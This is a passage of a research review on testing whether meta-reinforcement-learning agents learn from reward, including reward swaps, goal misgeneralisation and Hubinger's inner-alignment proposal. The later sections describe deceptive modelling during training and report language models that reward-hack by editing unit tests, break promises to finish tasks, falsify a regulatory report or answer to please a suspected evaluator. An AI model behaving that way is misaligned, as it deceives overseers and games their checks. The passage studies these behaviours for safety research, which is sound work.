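*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) measures how far apart the training tasks are instead of how many there are. Each task is a direction in space that the model has to infer from examples. The researchers trained transformers on tasks from a region around one central direction and tested them on tasks pointing almost exactly the opposite way. The transformers succeeded once the training region extended about 120° from the centre, regardless of the number of dimensions. Tasks more than 90° from the centre partly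 contradict the central task, so these transformers needed some training on contradictory tasks but not on the exact opposite.

A world with two objects worth +1 and −1 has only two reward assignments, so experimenters can't vary the assignment during training and still hold one back for the test. With more objects, or with rewards that vary in size, they could train the agent on many assignments and still hold some back.

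### Testing what training held fixed

Varying the reward assignment in training makes relearning more likely, but it also changes what a reward swap can show. If the heart is the good object in half the training lifetimes and the trap in the other half, the swapped world is one of the training tasks. A good score there shows that the agent can tell two familiar situations apart by their rewards. To test for a more general update rule, experimenters have to change something that stayed the same throughout training.

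| What training varies | Test that becomes an ordinary training task | What training may still hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects gives +1 | A reward swap at the start of a lifetime | Rewards never change within a lifetime |
| When the two objects exchange rewards | A reward swap in the middle of a lifetime | Exactly one object is good at any time |
| How observations and actions are coded | A channel swap | The few tasks behind the codes |

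Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, make the related criticism that earlier tests mostly changed the reward function or made simple changes to how the world responds. They trained transformers by distillation on six types of grid puzzle, such as crossing a field of lava or unlocking a door, with 400 tasks of each type, and tested them on four new types. The agents improved from early to later episodes with their weights frozen. The best results came from a version that also predicts its future reward and adds the prediction to its context.

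This is a harder test than moving the goal in a familiar room. But all ten types of puzzle use the same symbols for the grid, so an agent could still store in its weights that the symbol for lava marks something to avoid. To find out whether it had, Zhang and colleagues would have to swap the symbols for lava and for a safe square, and see whether the agent learned the new meanings from experience.

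## What a pass and a failure establish

In the heart-and-trap world, the recurrent meta-learner went on collecting hearts for a whole lifetime after hearts began to give a penalty. It is tempting to conclude that the agent had never learned how to learn from reward. The argument has two premises:

1. An agent with a general update rule would change its choices within the lifetime after a reward swap.
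2. This agent did not change its choices.

If the agent's choices did not change after the reward swap, and a general update rule would have adapted in time, then the agent has no such rule. Its behaviour shows whether its choices changed. It is harder to know whether a general rule would have adapted in time, and there are at least four reasons why it might not have.

### Why a general rule might not adapt

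An agent may fail because its lifetime is too short. If Kirsch and colleagues had stopped their test after the first few episodes, SymLA would have seemed unable to learn. But a short lifetime can't fully explain the recurrent meta-learner's failure, because it scored below zero, and a slow learner with no stored preference would have scored about zero.

The agent may also have a strong prior against a swap that it could still revise. In the red-and-blue example, each contrary observation multiplied the odds of a swap by 4. At that rate, the prior odds against a swap would have to be about 10³⁰ to 1 to outweigh fifty penalties, which is implausible. But a network might give each penalty much less weight. If each one multiplied the odds by only 1.04, fifty of them would multiply the odds by about 7, and a swap with prior odds of 999 to 1 against it would still be very unlikely. This agent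 would update in the right direction, but its choices would look like those of an agent that ignores reward. The difference would show up in its action probabilities, which would shift slightly after every penalty.

Even an agent with a very general learning rule can fail if it explores poorly. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested MAML, which meta-trains a network's starting weights and then learns each new task by gradient descent on the rewards. In one task, the agent got a reward only near a hidden goal on the edge of a circle, and its training goals had all been in one quarter of the circle. When the goal was elsewhere, the agent kept searching near the old quarter and never got a reward, so the gradients were zero and it learned nothing.

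Finally, the reward input may take values that the network never received in training. If training rewards lay between −1 and +1, a reward of 10 could push the hidden state into a region it never reached in training. A reward swap mostly avoids this problem because it reuses the same numbers, although a −1 on reaching a heart is a new combination. Experimenters can check for the problem by keeping the original reward assignment and changing only the sizes, for example to +2 and −2. If the score collapses, the agent handles unfamiliar numbers poorly, and its failure after a swap may have the same cause.

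A failure therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the agent, starting from its initial state and using the experience it collected itself, did not reverse its preference in the time available. For the heart-and-trap agent, this is still fairly strong evidence of a fixed policy, because the agent didn't need to explore to discover the penalties and the rewards had familiar sizes. The main alternative is that the agent revises its preference extremely slowly, which would make little practical difference within a lifetime of that length.

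### Training the failed agents again

Xiong and colleagues also tested what happens when agents that fail with frozen weights start training again. They compared MAML with RL² and with VariBAD, which trains a recurrent network to predict the environment and passes its summary of the task to a separate policy. The agents trained on one group of tasks and then faced tasks outside it:

- In navigation, the agent had to reach a hidden goal in a different quarter of the circle, and its reward was the negative of its distance from the goal.
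- The sparse version gave a reward only near the goal.
- A simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, had to run at speeds outside its training range, sometimes backwards.
- The same robot had to switch from matching a target speed to running as far as possible in one direction.
- Agents trained on the half-cheetah had to control a four-legged "ant", and the reverse.

They scored each agent against an identical one that learned the new task from scratch:

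$$c = \frac{R_{\text{adapted}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

A score of 1 means the meta-trained agent ended up as good as the one trained from scratch. A score of 0 means it did no better than an untrained network, and a negative score means it did worse.

| Agent | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah speed | Speed to direction | Cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
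| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², weights frozen | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², weights updated | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, weights frozen | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, weights updated | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The score of −0.49 for frozen RL² resembles the negative rewards in the heart-and-trap world. Suppose an untrained agent stays near the centre of the circle, about 1 from the goal, and the trained agent always walks to the middle of its old quarter. The trained agent then ends up about 1.4 from a goal in the middle of a neighbouring quarter and 2 from one in the middle of the opposite quarter. Ignoring walking time, its average score is about −0.6, not far from the measured value. The frozen agent was probably still able to reach a goal but was going to the wrong one.

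Both kinds of recurrent agent improved on every task once training resumed. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the updated agents also had far more experience. In navigation they had 2 million steps (20,000 episodes), while the frozen agents had only a few episodes. The scores are averages over only three random seeds, and Xiong and colleagues tested the best version of each network from its meta-training instead of the last.

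Xiong and colleagues write that methods like RL² "cannot" adapt to tasks outside their training distribution. Given the table, this must mean that the frozen update rule did not adapt, because the same network could represent a reasonable solution to most of the new tasks, and gradient descent could find one. If developers keep updating an agent's weights after deployment, a failed swap test is better evidence of a delay in relearning than of a permanent error, though the delay can be long. In most of the navigation tests, updated RL² and VariBAD agents took longer to reach their best performance than agents trained from scratch, so their earlier training slowed them down.

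In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues resumed meta-training on many of the new tasks at once. RL² then scored 0.84 in navigation and 0.98 on cheetah speeds, relative to agents meta-trained on those tasks from the beginning. This result makes it more likely that the recurrent agent in the heart-and-trap world would have coped with the swap if its meta-training had later included both reward assignments.

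### What a pass leaves open

A pass does not establish that an agent has a general update rule, because several simpler kinds of agent without one would also pass.

An agent that passes under both assignments must have memory, because the same image calls for different actions under the two. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) gives a general proof that memory is needed in such cases. Since only the rewards show which assignment is in force, past rewards must affect the agent's memory, and its memory must affect its choices, though one bit of memory is enough for this.

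An agent that recognises its training tasks needs only that bit. If it has trained on both assignments, it can store a policy for each and use the first reward to choose between them. Researchers sometimes take signs of such recognition as evidence of something more general. *METTA* (2026) tests an agent with a long memory on families of robot tasks that it hasn't trained on, and finds that its internal representations of the new tasks lie close to those of related training tasks. The paper describes this as a sign of "generalization beyond memorization", but an agent that treated each new task as the nearest familiar one would produce the same pattern.

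The network's architecture can also guarantee a pass, as SymLA's does once the agent can learn the original task. In that case, the swap adds no evidence about what meta-training has produced.

A third possibility is a habit that psychologists call win-stay, lose-shift. The agent repeats its last choice after a reward and takes the other object after a penalty. Two objects worth +1 and −1 allow only two assignments of value, and this habit works for both. If the agent starts with the wrong object, it gets one penalty, switches, and then collects +1 in every episode. An agent that learned each object's value would do the same, so no score in the two-object world could distinguish the two.

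More objects make the difference visible. With $n$ objects of distinct value there are $n!$ assignments, so four objects have 24. Suppose the four values are +2, +1, −1 and −2 and a lifetime lasts 50 episodes. The lose-shift agent keeps choosing the first object that gives a positive reward, which is the +1 object half of the time, so its total reward averages about 73. An agent that tries all four objects once and then stays with the best collects 92.

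With 24 assignments, experimenters can also keep some out of training. But if the agent can always choose among all four objects, the best policy depends only on which object is worth +2, so four stored policies would cover all 24 assignments. A better task would offer two objects in each episode and have the agent pick the more valuable one. Each assignment would then require a different set of choices across the six possible pairs.

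The experimenters could hold back four assignments, chosen so that each object has each value exactly once. In the remaining twenty, each object has each value five times, so no object is better on average. An agent that stored one policy for each of those twenty would have none that fits a held-out assignment, but it could still get five of the six pairs right by using the closest one. An average score would hide the pair it gets wrong, so the experimenters should look at each pair separately.

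### Predictions for five agents

We can compare these explanations by working out what five simple agents would do in the two-object world. Each agent's lifetime is 50 episodes, and it collects one object per episode.

- The fixed policy always goes to the heart.
- The agent with a strong prior starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the heart is the good object, and each reward changes those odds by a factor of 4. It assumes that the assignment never changes within a lifetime.
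- The task recogniser has trained equally on both assignments. It starts with either object, uses the first reward to decide which assignment is in force, and keeps to that decision.
- The lose-shift agent also starts with either object, and changes over after each penalty.
- The agent with a general rule keeps an estimate of every object's value. It tries each object once and takes the first reward as its estimate. Every later reward moves that estimate a fifth of the way towards the new value, while its estimates for the other objects shrink towards zero by a fifth per episode. It goes to the object with the highest estimate.

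After a swap at the start of the lifetime, the fixed policy gets a penalty in all 50 episodes. The strong prior takes five penalties to overturn, since 4⁵ is 1,024. The other three agents get one penalty at most. This test identifies the fixed policy and shows that the strong prior is slower to change, but it can't tell the other three apart.

Suppose the swap comes after 20 episodes with the original rewards. The recogniser has already made its decision and gets 30 penalties, the same as the fixed policy. The agent with the strong prior needs 20 penalties to cancel the 20 expected rewards and five more to change its choice. The lose-shift agent switches after one penalty. For the agent with the general rule, the heart's estimate falls from 1 to 0.60, 0.28, 0.02 and then −0.18, while the trap's has shrunk almost to zero, so it switches after four penalties. The lose-shift agent recovers faster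 than this one, so the fastest recovery doesn't necessarily come from the most general rule.

In the test with a new object, the heart and trap keep their original values, and an object worth +2 appears after ten episodes. By then, the first four agents are collecting +1 from the heart. None of them has a reason to try anything else, because two have no policy for a third object, one has a strong prior that covers only two assignments, and the lose-shift agent hasn't had a penalty. The agent with the general rule tries the new object and stays with it. In a real test, the network would need to receive the new object through an input channel it had also used in training. Otherwise, a failure might only reflect untrained weights.

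As a control, the experimenter swaps the rewards but sets the reward input to zero throughout. The fixed policy and the strong prior then lead to the heart every time, for an average of −1. The other agents have no evidence and average zero over many lifetimes. If a real agent scores well here, it must be getting its information from something other than the reward. The control is also worth running on language models, since *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) reports that reward affects their output only about 14% as much as the recorded behaviour does.

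In the last test, the experimenter swaps the rewards from the start and makes each one correct only 80% of the time, so the better object gives +0.6 on average and the worse one −0.6. The agent with the strong prior switches once penalties outnumber rewards by five, which takes about eight episodes. The recogniser's first reward misleads it in a fifth of lifetimes, so its average is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. The lose-shift agent leaves the better object after 20% of visits and the worse one after 80%, so in the long run it spends a fifth of its episodes at the worse object and also averages 0.36. These two agents differ only within lifetimes, where the recogniser is right or wrong throughout and the lose-shift agent keeps making occasional mistakes. The agent with the general rule switches only after a run of bad luck, and its average settles a little below 0.6.

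| Agent | Swap from the start | Swap after 20 episodes | New object worth +2 | Reward withheld | Noisy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 50 penalties | 30 penalties | Ignores it | −1 on average | −0.6 on average |
| Strong prior | 5 penalties | 25 penalties | Ignores it | −1 on average | +0.6 after about 8 episodes |
| Task recogniser | At most 1 penalty | 30 penalties | Ignores it | 0 on average | +0.36, with a fifth of lifetimes wrong throughout |
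| Lose-shift | At most 1 penalty | 1 penalty | Ignores it | 0 on average | +0.36, with mistakes in most lifetimes |
| General rule | At most 1 penalty | 4 penalties | Moves to it | 0 on average | Slightly below +0.6 |

The two swaps and the new object are enough to separate all five. A trained network might not match any row exactly. For example, it could recognise familiar tasks and use something like lose-shift in unfamiliar ones.

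### Comparing the agent with a known algorithm

Researchers can also ask whether an agent carries out the same computation as an algorithm they already understand. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each of ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, with 20 steps per lifetime. The networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal solution, and the researchers also compared the networks' hidden states with that solution.

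Their method treats each agent as a machine that moves from state to state as it receives inputs. One machine can simulate another if we can translate every state of the second into a state of the first, so that both then produce the same outputs and move to matching states. In practice, the comparison had three steps:

1. They gave the network and the Bayes-optimal agent the same history. In the bandits, they took the actions and rewards from the trained network's own play.
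2. They trained a separate network to translate one agent's states into the other's, and another to translate in the opposite direction.
3. They measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much the outputs changed when an agent acted on a translated state.

The Bayes-optimal agent could simulate the trained networks very well, but the networks didn't always simulate it accurately. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks retain more information than they need. For example, the Bayes-optimal agent is in the same state after the coin tosses heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, since only the counts matter. A recurrent network may be in a different state after each sequence, and no translation can map the agent's single state to both.

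Untrained networks served as a control for the same analysis. In the bandits, their states often translated into the Bayes-optimal ones about as well as the trained networks' states did. A large random network tends to end up in a different state after every history, so its state contains a record of everything that has happened, even though the network can't use it. Decoding an object's value from an agent's hidden state therefore doesn't alone show that the agent has learned the value.

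*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison for RL² on a wider range of tasks. In one, an agent chooses between two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other, and can listen for the tiger first for a small loss of reward. RL² came close to the best possible score on most tasks, but its states differed from the Bayes-optimal ones. A second agent, also trained to predict its next observation and reward, had states that matched the Bayes-optimal ones more closely.

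The difference seems to matter on new tasks. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on a version of the tiger task in which the tiger moves and listening is right 70% of the time, then tested them with listening right 80% of the time. The predictive agent averaged −15.9 and RL² averaged −25.6. But RL² probably did worse in training too, so its internal states may not explain the whole gap.

Matching the Bayes-optimal agent also has limited meaning. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain those situations were. If the heart is good in every training task, a network could match the Bayes-optimal agent perfectly and still fail every reward swap. For a swap test, researchers would therefore need to include swapped histories in the comparison and use a reference algorithm that allows for both reward assignments.

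Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, developed tests that need only an agent's action probabilities. They studied transformers trained on bandit histories, some of which had learned to predict the best arm and others the next action and reward. In theory, this kind of training can produce Thompson sampling, which chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the rewards so far. An agent that works this way has to meet two conditions:

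- If two histories contain the same number of pulls and the same total reward for each arm, the agent must give the same action probabilities after both. In one test, Chen, Du and colleagues sorted each history by reward. In another, they replaced an arm's rewards with different numbers that had the same average.
- The agent's current probabilities must equal the average of its later ones when it continues the history using its own predictions. If it could expect to favour an arm more later on, it should already favour it more now.

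The transformers failed nearly all of these tests, and one type failed even on bandits where its rewards closely followed those of Thompson sampling. Similar rewards are therefore weak evidence that an agent uses the same algorithm. Agents whose architecture ignored the order of the history passed the sorting test automatically but still failed the others.

These results don't rule out a general update rule. UCB, for example, learns from reward on any bandit but isn't a form of Thompson sampling. With 5,000 samples per test, even a small departure produces a clear statistical failure, so the tests are better evidence that the agents differ from Thompson sampling than of how much they differ. The sorting test also assumes that rewards never change within a lifetime. An agent prepared for changes should fail it, because it should give recent rewards more weight.

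In very simple networks, researchers can read the algorithm directly from the weights. Jiuqi Wang and colleagues trained a simplified transformer on 20,000 random prediction tasks in each of 20 runs. On average, the trained weights closely matched those that carry out temporal-difference learning. They matched even when the training targets were complete observed returns, which come from a different method, so the network didn't simply reproduce the algorithm used to train it. This is stronger evidence than any behavioural test provides, but it applies only to a network that doesn't choose actions.

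Behaviour can still help narrow down which rule a larger network uses. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) compares how well a transformer navigates a grid from places it visited only before finding any reward and from places it visited only afterwards. The transformer did equally well from both, which counts against a rule that gives credit only to the steps leading up to a reward.

### A recommended design

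A good reward-swap study would choose its test tasks before looking at any results. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) has a useful protocol. It draws training tasks from a pool of a million, uses 64 others for development, and keeps 256 more for the final test. It reports results from the last version of each trained network and adjusts nothing for the longer tests. In a swap study, the held-out set should include both reward assignments and layouts, which is a reason to use four objects instead of two.

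Experimenters should compare the trained agent with several baselines. Scripted versions of the fixed policy and the lose-shift habit show what an agent can score without learning the objects' values, and a hand-written learning algorithm shows how quickly an agent can relearn them. The experimenters should also meta-train the same recurrent network on varied assignments. If that network passes and the original one fails, they can attribute the failure to the training tasks. If both fail, the network or the training method may be at fault.

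Controls can test other explanations for a failure. The agent should run with the original rewards for as long as it does with the swapped ones, to check that its memory lasts. It should also be tested on the original assignment with rewards of unfamiliar sizes, to check whether the sizes alone cause it to fail. To test whether poor exploration is the cause, the experimenters can choose the agent's actions for the first ten episodes so that it collects every object, then let it choose its own. If it then picks the right object, its update rule works and the failure came from poor exploration.

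Other controls for testing a pass include withholding the reward, adding noise and swapping the rewards partway through the lifetime. If the architecture treats the objects alike, it guarantees equal scores before and after the swap, and the researchers should say so.

The number of meta-training runs matters more than the number of test lifetimes, because all the lifetimes of one trained network share the same weights. The table shows the largest share of runs that could be capable of passing while still leaving at least a 5% chance that every run tested fails.

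| Meta-training runs, all failing | Share that could still pass | Studies with this many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Kirsch and colleagues; Xiong and colleagues |
| 5 | 45% | Kuo and colleagues, as a minimum |
| 10 | 26% | Mikulik and colleagues |
| 20 | 14% | Jiuqi Wang and colleagues |

Ten runs seem a reasonable minimum, and twenty would be better if the first few give different results. Researchers should report how many runs passed, since an average across passes and failures may not describe any of the networks.

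Researchers should also plot the reward for every episode of the lifetime, to show what Moeini and colleagues call "in-context improvement". They should include some individual lifetimes, because an average curve can't distinguish a task recogniser that is wrong in a fifth of lifetimes from a lose-shift agent that is wrong in a fifth of episodes. They should report action probabilities alongside choices, since these could reveal an agent that is slowly revising a strong preference but whose lifetime ends before its behaviour changes.

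## Whether the agent follows the observed reward or a stored goal

Reward swaps test whether the rewards an agent receives change its choices, and by what rule. AI safety researchers also want to know what the agent pursues, and the same behaviour can be a failure on one question and a success on the other. If a swap makes hearts give a penalty, an agent that keeps collecting them has failed to learn. But if its developers still want hearts, and the penalties come from a broken sensor or from someone tampering with the reward input, the agent is right to keep collecting them and would fail at its job if it adapted.

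### Hubinger's proposal

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2019) proposed training an agent with its previous reward as part of its observation, then altering that input at test time while leaving the true reward unchanged. Researchers would measure how much the agent keeps optimising the original reward and how much it switches to the altered one. Hubinger recommends a network with an LSTM or a transformer, so that the agent can keep track of its reward over several steps. A recurrent meta-learner has the same inputs and memory, though Hubinger doesn't ask for training over many tasks.

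The experiment is meant to show whether a network stores its goal internally or reads it from something in its environment. In a comment below the post, Hubinger describes three cases, all of which assume a trained network that itself searches for good actions:

- In internalisation, training writes the goal into the network's parameters.
- In corrigible modelling, the network forms a concept such as "what humans value" as part of its model of the world, and training directs its goal at whatever that concept picks out.
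- In deceptive modelling, the network forms the same concept but serves it only as a means of surviving training.

An agent that has purely internalised its goal should either succeed on the old reward and fail on the new one, or do badly on both. It might do badly on both because the altered input disrupts a network that never received such input in training. An agent that purely models its goal should fail on the old reward and succeed on the new one. The test can't distinguish corrigible from deceptive modelling, since the agent may act on the altered reward in either case.

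Hubinger proposes two comparison conditions. In one, the agent never receives its reward as an input, so its score measures how well a network does using only what it learned in training. In the other, the agent receives the reward that each available action would bring next. Beside a heart, for example, it would receive +1 for moving onto it. The agent could then choose the action with the highest number without telling hearts from traps, so this condition should encourage it to follow the input. Several squares away, all the numbers would be zero, so the agent would still need the image.

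Hubinger also suggests adding noise to the observed reward, or passing it through a randomly initialised neural network. Noise makes the observed reward less useful, which should favour a stored goal. The random network would force the agent to work out what the network's output means before following it.

The outcome probably depends on the training tasks as much as on the network, because an agent has to follow the reward input only if the rewarded object changes from task to task.

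### What the heart-and-trap result implies

We can work out the result of one version of Hubinger's test from the heart-and-trap experiment. Once the weights are frozen, reward affects an agent only through its reward input. Suppose hearts truly give +1 and traps −1, but the input reports −1 for hearts and +1 for traps. The agent then receives the same images and numbers as after a reward swap, so it behaves the same way, although its true score is different.

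| Agent | What it collects when the input is altered | True reward per episode | Reported reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a stored goal of collecting hearts | Hearts | +1 | −1 |
| Has a fixed habit of approaching hearts | Hearts | +1 | −1 |
| Follows the observed reward | Traps, once it has learned | −1 | +1 |
| Fails because the input is unfamiliar | Either object equally often | 0 | 0 |

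Kirsch and colleagues' recurrent meta-learner kept collecting hearts after the swap. If only the reward input had changed, and not the true reward, it would have kept earning true reward, as Hubinger predicts for an agent with an internalised goal. SymLA learned to collect traps, so under the same change it would have gained reported reward but lost true reward, as Hubinger predicts for an agent that reads its goal from the environment. It adapted largely because its shared parameters can't store which object is good. An agent that always adapts to its reward input will pass reward-swap tests, but it will also follow false rewards.

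A stored goal and a fixed habit explain the recurrent agent's behaviour equally well. The network may have learned which move to make for each arrangement of the image without representing hearts as something to obtain. Hubinger's predictions are for a network that searches for good actions, and the experiment doesn't show that this one did.

Experimenters could look for signs of planning by putting a wall between the agent and the heart. An agent that plans would go round the wall, while one that simply steps towards hearts would push against it. If training had included many walls, however, the agent could also have learned to go round them out of habit.

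SymLA's behaviour is similarly ambiguous. Its learned rule may strengthen whatever actions preceded a reward without representing reward as a goal. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that "RL agent" can mean either an agent trained by reinforcement learning or one that tries to maximise its reward. Training an agent by reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that it tries to maximise reward.

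### Running right or reaching the end

The distinction between goals and habits also matters for the best-known example of an agent that learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the goal its designers intended.

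CoinRun agents normally receive only the picture of the game. Without a reward input or further training, an agent that misses the coin can't learn that it should have collected it. The recurrent meta-learner in the grid world received a penalty for every heart and collected hearts anyway, so its failure, unlike the CoinRun agent's, is evidence about how it responds to reward.

Simply moving right accounts for most of what these agents do. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin could be somewhere other than the end. A program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the agent gained the extra 3.63 percentage points by avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. Saying that the agent wants to reach the end therefore explains little more than saying that it moves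 right. However, the agents of Langosco and colleagues missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so the coin seems to have had some influence on them.

A small amount of variation in training can change the result. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the resulting agent could collect coins anywhere in the level. During this training, running to the end no longer earned every reward, just as always choosing the heart stops working when the reward assignment varies.

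### Goals that persist after training moves on

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a sequence of training stages affects an agent's later choices. They trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. The agents saw only an image of the maze and did not receive the reward as an input. Some trained on one goal and others on two in succession, for 3 million steps per goal.

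Brown and Young then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on, and ran 100 episodes per pair. They trained 298 agents and analysed the preferences of the 108 whose training mazes contained only the goal object.

Nothing in the training of these 108 agents determined how they should choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the agent's probability of choosing object A over object B as

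$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and features of an agent's first goal often kept their value after a second stage that didn't reward them.

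A simple model explains much of this. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training changes the values of the goal's features until they sum to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4, and all feature values start at zero and change equally fast during training. We compare an agent trained on a red cross and then on a red diamond with one trained only on the red diamond.

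| Feature | After the red cross | After the red cross, then the red diamond | After the red diamond only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The cross keeps its value through the second stage. Red gains extra value because both goals share it, and the diamond gains only half as much as it would have in training from scratch. Brown and Young found all three effects in their agents. In this example, the agent would prefer the red cross, worth 5, to its latest goal, the red diamond, worth 4. When it reached one of the two, it would choose the cross about 73% of the time.

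The full model also lets learning speed vary between features and lets features affect one another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the agents' preferences.

Consistent preferences across hundreds of pairs are harder to explain by a single habit such as running right. They still don't prove that the network represents a goal, because a network that only steers more strongly towards some shapes would produce the same scores. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, and used one type of network and one learning algorithm throughout.

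If the same persistence occurs in recurrent meta-learners, the history of meta-training could affect the result of a reward-swap test. An agent trained first with hearts always good, and later on both reward assignments, might still favour hearts. Experimenters could check for this by comparing it with an agent trained on both assignments from the start.

### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

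An agent that pursues reward should respond to information about what will be rewarded, even before any reward arrives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests this in language models, which can learn such information from text. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs, for example during training. The researchers change the model's beliefs by training it further on a small set of new text (finetuning).

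The method has four steps:

1. The researchers describe two fictional worlds. In one, the grader rewards a certain feature of computer code and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite feature. In the other, the two preferences are exchanged.
2. A language model turns each description into about 9,200 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents describe what the authorities prefer, but never show an AI model acting on those preferences, so the finetuned model has no such behaviour to imitate.
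3. The researchers finetune one copy of the model on each set of documents.
4. They give both copies the same tasks, with no mention of the conflict in the prompt, and count how often each copy's code has the feature.

Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be the rate of feature $f$ in the copy trained on documents in which the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers its opposite. The measure is

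$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. As in a reward swap, the experimenters exchange two assignments and look for a change in behaviour, but they do this by changing the weights. The result is therefore about what the model pursues, not how it learns from reward within its context.

The documents also describe an opposing authority's preference so that the model's behavior isn't misread. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then finetuned it on documents about a fictional EU rule. The model followed the rule, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply. If documents described only the grader's preference, a model could likewise infer that users shared it and follow it for their sake.

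For most comparisons, the researchers convert each copy's rate $R$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, and then take the difference. If a model already uses a feature almost every time, its rate can't rise much, so a difference in percentage points would understate the effect.

### The trend over training

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. They used three neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This required 36 finetuned models per checkpoint.

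Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's lead over each of the three other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, which suggests that later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The trend was clear on short Python problems but weaker and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

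The researchers also replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with log-odds calculated from the reported rates.

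| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

At the late checkpoint, 87% was close to the rate before finetuning, so most of the difference came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. Those documents made the model much more honest. The result supports the concern that a model may behave honestly in tests only because it expects the grader to reward honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

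### Validation on models with known dispositions

The gap is a useful measure only if it reflects which authority a model favours. To test this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure correctly identified the favoured authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. That seems plausible, but the measure still didn't always identify the authority a version was trained to please.

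A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to reward-hack by editing the unit tests instead of solving the problem. On list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood's impression was that the training had affected Kimi K2.5 less, which is consistent with the smaller change.

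### Why not state the preferences in the prompt?

Højmark and colleagues also tried the much easier method of stating both preferences in the prompt and swapping them between runs, but they distrust it as a way to compare checkpoints. A model may disbelieve an odd claim in its prompt, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops. It may also recognise the stated conflict as a test and give the answer it expects the evaluator to want. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Its answer would count as evidence against reward-seeking, although its reasoning was reward-seeking.

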